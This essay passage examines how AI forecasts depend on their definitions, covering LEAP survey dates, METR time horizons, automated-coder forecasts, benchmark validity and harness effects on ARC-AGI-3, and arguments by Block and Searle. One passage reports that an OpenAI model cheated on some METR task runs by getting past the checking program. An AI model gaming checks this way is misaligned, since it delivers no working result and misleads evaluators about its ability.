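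The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A system that met this standard for lawyers, accountants and programmers but not for psychotherapists would fail. A system that excelled at 90% of all office tasks would also fail if most of the remaining 10% belonged to a few occupations.

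A footnote in the same article describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This standard is harder to meet because the best human is better than the 90th percentile, but also easier because the system could fail completely in some occupations. A reader who relied on the footnote would apply the panel's dates to a different event.

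The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047 under the same assumption.

These conditional medians are earlier than unconditional ones would be. Someone with exactly the experts' figures would put the probability of agreement at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three-quarters of 80%). If that probability rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the conditional median. This is only an approximation for the panel, because the person with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

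The missing 20% includes AGI after 2100 and futures in which suitable machines exist but most panellists don't accept that they meet the definition, so not all of it is doubt about technology. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year survey, which meant respondents also had to imagine who would be on the panel in 2050 or 2090. In 1964, Campaigne wondered who would judge a machine that excelled all human beings. In LEAP the panel is the judge, but nobody can know what its standards will be half a century ahead.

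The LEAP experts' date is about twenty years later than the Metaculus median for the first general AI system, although a machine doesn't need a body to meet LEAP's definition. Metaculus requires the machine to pass four tests, while LEAP requires it to outperform excellent professionals throughout office work. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other. The forecasters also differ, and Metaculus users made their latest forecasts five months after the panel made its own, so it is unclear how much of the gap the definitions explain.

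### How often a system must succeed

LEAP also asked about a measurement by METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, mostly in software. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's *time horizon* at 50% is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Its horizon at 80% is the equivalent length for an 80% success rate, which is shorter.

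The date depends heavily on the success rate a question requires. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model by the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The first figure is at least five times the second, or at least 2.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months and the ratio stays the same, models will meet a question's criteria at least nine months later if it requires 80% success rather than 50%.

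Neither success rate is obviously the right one. A programmer who can check a result in a minute may be happy with a system that fails half the time, while a hospital could not use one that fails one time in five. Both rates measure how reliably the machine performs, which is separate from the forecaster's confidence. The median LEAP expert, for example, gave a 50% chance that some system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, where 80% is the success rate the system would have to meet.

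LEAP asked experts about this measurement in two ways, and their answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began, which is a little more than one doubling in about eight months. But the median expert did not expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030, which allows at least three years for only slightly more than one further doubling.

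They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or thought that METR would run out of suitable tasks. But the pattern resembles one in the AI Impacts surveys, where people's forecasts differed depending on whether they named a date themselves or the organisers fixed it for them. Superforecasters' answers are easier to reconcile. They gave almost the same figure for the end of 2026, 3.5 hours, and 2028 as the date for eight hours. The public's date for eight hours was 2037.

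The experts' forecast for the end of the year was nearly out of date by 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview to its results, three days before the last survey answers were due.

A definition must also specify what counts as success. In June 2026 METR reported that the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds without cheating in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is within the model's 50% horizon only under the second and third rules.

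METR did not regard the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, and its tasks become less informative at these lengths. Still, 71 hours is 2.7 doublings above 11 hours, and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings above it. At four months per doubling, a forecaster who starts from the highest figure will expect any given horizon about a year and a half sooner than one who starts from the lowest, even if both use the same records of the same runs.

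Cheating counts as a failure for a user who wanted working software, because a model that only got past the program that checks the result has not provided it. But the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been available, so counting the run as a failure could underestimate its ability.

### The required horizon for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used METR's horizons to forecast the arrival of an *automated coder*. By its definition, one arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No benchmark measures this preference, so the forecasters have to estimate the 80% horizon such a system would need.

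In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced this requirement from three years of human work to one. In the same update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a constant doubling time of four months, dividing the requirement by three saves

4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3 months

which is roughly a third of the total change.

The definition of the automated coder stayed the same, but Kokotajlo had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and concluded that a shorter horizon would be enough. He revised his opinion of how the proxy relates to the target, which is a legitimate response to evidence, whereas the organisers of the RAND study replaced the event itself. But someone who saw only Kokotajlo's new date might think that all of the change came from faster progress on the benchmark.

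Other changes in the update did come from the measurements. The forecasters switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added results for three recent models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

The median of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4.5, but the update mentions no cut in Lifland's required horizon. So other changes were enough to move a date by a year and a half, although a more distant date also moves more when the doubling time falls.

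The calculation of six months also assumes that every doubling takes equally long, which Kokotajlo's model does not. The best 80% horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. If a year of work is about 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is 10.4 doublings away, or 41 to 42 months at a constant four months each. That would put the automated coder in autumn 2029, more than a year after his median. In his model, progress speeds up as AI systems begin to help with AI research, and each improvement can also lengthen the horizon by more than the one before.

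Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches one year of work after about 27 months, in the middle of 2028. It reaches three years of work only two months later, because the doublings are short by then. On these assumptions, cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by two months rather than six, and the shorter doubling time accounts for most of the change in Kokotajlo's date.

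Lifland explained some of his disagreements with Kokotajlo in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo thinks that an automated coder might need to handle only tasks long enough to keep its own improvement going, so that its horizon always stays ahead of the work it has to do. Lifland said he did not fully understand this argument. He attributed the largest remaining difference to intuition. Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in coding agents was leading to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt that progress was slower.

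### The August update

By August 2026 the project no longer relied on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. They added forecasts based on the leading AI company's revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and gave uplift the most weight.

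A simple version of the uplift forecast needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubled engineers' speed, an uplift of 2, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles every five months. It must grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date in spring 2028. The project's full model implies a requirement of 32 instead of 20, and using that figure would add only three or four months. The date therefore depends less on the uncertain requirement than it did with horizons, where nobody can say whether the right figure is a month, a year or infinite.

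The date depends much more on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04, the low end of a METR study's range, as roughly a lower bound. METR thought its results were biased downwards, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In a survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees' estimates averaged 4, though Lifland and colleagues recognise that employees may overestimate how much the tools help them. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives one in 2027.

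Their dates became only slightly earlier overall. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him basically the same answer. He chose the parameters for all three methods, however, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The forecasters said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

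The August update, the AI Futures Project's latest timelines update as of 2 October 2026, also settled what the dates refer to. The forecasters had not been clear about whether they were predicting when an automated coder would actually appear or when it would appear if only technical difficulty slowed it down. Their documentation implied the first, but some of them had explicitly assumed the second. RAND's weapons panel had a similar problem in 1964, when its members apparently assumed a decision to build each weapon.

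From August on, all the project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments halted the largest training runs for two years, an automated coder would probably arrive later, but the project's forecasters would have no reason to change their date.

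## Whether passing a test establishes the claim

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to judge which result on a set of software tasks would mean that an automated coder existed. Anyone who uses a test as a proxy has to make a similar judgement once a machine passes it. They may conclude that the machine has the ability the test was meant to measure, that it understands what it is doing, or that it now matters in the world. A score can be good evidence for one of these conclusions and almost none for the others.

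### From a score to an ability

A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the quality it is said to measure. A written driving test has good construct validity as a measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but poor validity as a measure of whether they can park.

A test score means less if the questions were in the machine's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, and it has seen 30 of a test's 100 problems along with their answers. If it recalls those 30 and solves 60% of the other 70, it scores 72%, but it would score only 60% on new problems. A developer can also raise the score without using the test questions, by training the model on thousands of problems built to the same pattern. The model then has a real ability, but it may be much narrower than the test's name suggests.

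These problems are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and concluded that these weaknesses undermined the claims people based on the results.

The way testers connect a model to a test also matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). A program called a *harness* passes the state of the game to the model, collects its moves and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's new model on two harnesses. The Standard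 harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning switched off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
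| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first and third of these figures come from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that it published the comparison too. The two scores came from different harnesses. Astra led Sol by 92 percentage points in that comparison but by 55 when both used the same harness, so 37 of the points come from changing the harness.

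It isn't obvious which harness better measures the ability to learn a new game. A person learning a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, but a model on the Standard harness has only its notes, so its score depends partly on how good those notes are. OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained, while no leading model got past the first on the official harness. However, an adapter built around one company's software makes it hard to compare that company's models with others, and a developer who helps design the set-up can tailor it to the test. Averaging the two scores would be wrong because they measure different things.

 

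A forecast of "September 2026" for the first AI score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore have been right under one set of rules, while under the other the question stayed open after Astra's result. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His statement was limited to the benchmark, and ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was an artificial general intelligence. Small games with fixed rules test how quickly a system learns, but not whether it can run a project for a year.

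### A machine that looks up its replies

Even a machine that can converse about anything might do so without thinking. The philosopher Ned Block tried to prove this with an imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against a strong version of the behaviourist definition, which counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. A system can't meet this definition just by getting lucky or fooling a gullible judge.

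1. Programmers list every sentence with which an interrogator could begin, and write one sensible reply to each. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.
2. Under each reply they list every sentence the interrogator could type next, and write a reply to each of those. They continue until every possible conversation lasts an hour.
3. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

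Block described a machine whose programmers thought of all its clever remarks beforehand. If they do their job properly, it replies sensibly to everything for an hour, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own chess ability from them.

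Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called *psychologism*. He didn't require a machine to work as people do. He thought Martians with a completely different psychology could be intelligent, as long as their replies didn't come from something like a lookup table of stored replies.

### The size of the table

Block made a rough estimate of the number of conversations. He took a figure of 10³⁰ for the grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

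(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations. The branching version needs fewer entries because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 sentences, it has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) allowed longer remarks of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words. He counted about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. Fifty turns then give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ branches, though McDermott's own total is 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently because of a slip in multiplication. He put the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. A Planck length is far smaller than any known particle, but even at one entry per cubic Planck length, the table for the first turn alone would not fit in the observable universe.

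Stuart Shieber, who had criticised the first Loebner contest, turned the calculation round and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), Shieber put the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits, and rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible conversations. A table of that size therefore runs out after

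log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 characters

or about 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. Without the rounding, the limit is about 400 characters. Eighty extra orders of magnitude buy the machine only some fifty words. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber added the time that signals need to cross such an enormous store, and *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the resulting limit as a few seconds.

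LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed conversation tests of 5 and 15 minutes, stores about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. By the same formula, a complete table of that size would cover about 43 characters, or eight or nine words. So the model must compose its replies somehow, although it may use many memorised phrases.

### Whether it matters that the table is impossible

Block knew that his machine was probably impossible to build, but he replied that it only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. If someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried person, an imaginary unmarried woman is enough to refute the definition. His argument seems right, and Shieber accepts it. But forecasters only need to know whether machines that people can actually build would pass without being intelligent, and Block's table, which would be larger than the universe, gives them no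 reason to think so.

Shieber proposed treating a pass as statistical evidence. If a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, then by his formula the chance that it responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen tests is about 1 in 10²⁷. The weak point is the random choice, because human interrogators return to the same few topics. In Jones and Bergen's games, most of them made small talk. A machine could therefore do well on the questions people tend to ask and badly on the rest.

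Block also suggested a smaller machine that combined some stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. The size calculation doesn't rule this out, because such a machine doesn't need an entry for every conversation. McDermott replied that nobody had shown how a few tricks could shrink the table enough, and that doing so would require solving the hard problems of AI research. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber claimed only to have answered Block's argument. He left open whether another argument shows that the test is insufficient.

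McDermott also doubted that the table would be unintelligent. Suppose a program modelled a human mind and deserved to be called intelligent. An automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table that gives the same replies, much as programmers sometimes store the results of a calculation to save time later. McDermott thought that anyone who credited the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. One could object that the thinking happened while the table was being filled in, and that using the table afterwards is like reading out an old exam script. *Behaviorism and psychologism* takes a third position, that the machine does lack intelligence but its linguistic behaviour shows this without appeal to its inner processes.

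### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) made the broader claim that no program, however compact or sophisticated, is enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, even though that isn't stated in the story.

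Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. People outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and what he hands back the answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs those rules as a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't either.

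According to the *systems reply*, the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't, because he is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, no system inside him does. Logic alone doesn't guarantee that, since parts often have properties that the whole lacks. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the English system knows the story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He argued that the only reason to think the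 Chinese system understands more is that it passes the test, and that whether passing is enough is what the two sides disagree about.

Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But his own argument relies on the man in the Chinese room reporting that he understands nothing, and nobody had claimed that the man, who does the job of the computer's processor, understood Chinese. The amount of computation may also influence people's intuitions. LLaMa-3.1-405B performs roughly 405 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. At one multiplication a second, the man would need about 13,000 years to do the same, and it is hard to know what to conclude from imagining this.

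The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists five other standard replies. One, the other minds reply, is that we judge from behaviour whether other people understand, and should judge machines the same way. Searle responded that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in other people. For a forecaster, detection is the practical question, although people have evidence about each other that they lack about a program, such as having similar brains.

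No further examination could settle the dispute, because both sides already agree about what the room's answers would be. Someone persuaded by Searle can expect machines to pass every written test by 2030 and still answer "never" when asked when a program will understand one. (He didn't think that machines as such can't think. He regarded brains as machines, and allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers could think too.)

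### Comprehension at RAND

Gordon and Helmer told their automation panel to interpret "comprehend" as the ability to respond to printed questions, a definition that Block's table and Searle's room would both satisfy. A few months earlier, other researchers had reached a different view of the word at a four-week RAND symposium in the summer of 1963. *Computers and Comprehension* (Kochen, MacKay and colleagues, 1964), which reports on the symposium, holds that a system, natural or artificial, understands a feature of its environment if its internal organisation can take adequate account of that feature. The system must have something equivalent to an internal model of what it understands.

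To understand language, a system also needs to learn and to distinguish what it is told from what it experiences directly. Kochen and colleagues added that the system needs a model of communication to tell a description from a symptom. For instance, a cough and the sentence "I have a cold" are both evidence of a cold, but only the sentence can be a lie.

Neither definition entails the other. A lookup table could respond to printed questions without any model of their subject matter. An animal that finds its way home may have a good model of the landscape but be unable to answer a question, and Kochen and colleagues expressly allowed for understanding that a system can't put into words. The panel's date for a machine that responds to questions therefore gives neither an earliest nor a latest date for one that understands in the symposium's sense. Maron, who took part in the symposium, connected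 the two approaches in *The Logic of Interrogating a Digital Computer* (1964) by asking how a machine would have to organise its information to produce "comprehension-like behavior".

The symposium's definition is harder to use in a forecast, because someone would have to look inside the machine and decide whether what they found was a model. Some evidence of this kind exists. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand. This looks much more like a model of the games than a table of moves does. Searle would not count it as understanding, because he regarded rules written in symbols as just more symbols, but he and the symposium meant different things by the word.

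### From ability to significance

RAND's automation panel first considered an item about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. Neither a perfect test score nor real understanding would establish that this had happened, because significance depends on a machine's role in the world. RAND's phrase "high-IQ machines" describes what machines can do, but not who relies on them or what they decide.

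Forecasters could measure a machine's role directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as of August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads this work under human supervision. This measure is closer to the original RAND item than an IQ score, because it concerns a machine's role in an organisation and compares that role with people's.

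The figure has serious limits, though. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and used its own models to make the ratings. Outside raters could check a sample of the work, ideally without seeing the models' ratings. The figure also covers only one company, which builds AI and has more reason than most to hand work over to AI.

A rising share also doesn't necessarily mean that machines are replacing people. Suppose people at a company lead 100 projects, and AI then makes another 35 minor projects cheap enough to attempt and leads them all. AI's share is 26%, although people lead as many projects as before. Its share would be much smaller if the company weighted projects by importance. It is also unclear how much a project depends on the machine's judgement when the machine "leads" it, because the word could apply whether a supervisor checks every decision and reverses a third of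 them or approves everything unread.

The AI Futures Project's automated coder is also partly a measure of role, since it depends on what a company would give up rather than lose its AI. But dependence isn't enough for the RAND item. Modern cities would fail within days without electricity, yet nobody considers the power grid a significant intelligence. The target claim requires both ability and role, and a forecaster with good measures of both must still decide how much of the world's business a machine has to direct to count as the *most* significant. That decision can move the date by decades, as it did for Ana and Ben.

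### Moving the goalposts

People who build AI systems have long complained that sceptics demand a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one. Sceptics must do this if they accept the rule Campaigne quoted from Meszar, that any mental process a machine can reproduce is not thinking. In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1963), Paul Armer of RAND suggested treating intelligence as a continuum along which machines could advance. On that view, a machine that passes a test has made progress even if it is still far from human ability, and a harder test marks a point further along.

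Sceptics can reply that a pass sometimes exposes a bad test. When 960 lines of Perl reached an average IQ score, the sensible conclusion was that the score meant less for programs than for people. The reply can be put in numbers. Suppose someone thinks a machine has an even chance of having some ability, and that a machine with the ability passes a certain test 90% of the time and one without it 10% of the time. After a pass, they should put the chance that it has the ability at

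(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

If forecasters see a machine pass the test and then learn that machines without the ability pass it 60% of the time, the pass supports only a 60% estimate that the machine has the ability, so they have good reason to lower their estimate.

However, the argument also limits what sceptics can say. Someone who regards a pass as no evidence of an ability must think that machines with and without it are equally likely to pass. They would then be equally likely to fail, so a failure was no evidence either, and anyone who used to cite machines' failures as proof of their limits should withdraw that argument.

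It also matters whether the critic raised the objection before the machine passed. In December 2024, when an OpenAI model did well on the first version of ARC Prize's benchmark, ARC Prize wrote that passing the test would not amount to achieving AGI. Its later refusal to call Astra an AGI is consistent with that statement, even though the benchmark has "AGI" in its name. An objection that appears only after a pass deserves more suspicion, particularly if it would apply equally to people who passed, or if the critic can't name any result that would satisfy them.

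Enthusiasts also change the test, usually to make it easier to pass. The organisers of the 2014 Turing test event treated a forecast of 30% as a pass mark, and the reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used a different test for each model. Writing resolution criteria in advance prevents both sides from changing the event once the result is known. If people later learn that the event was a poor proxy, the forecast should still resolve as written, and the next question should reflect what they learned and have a different name.
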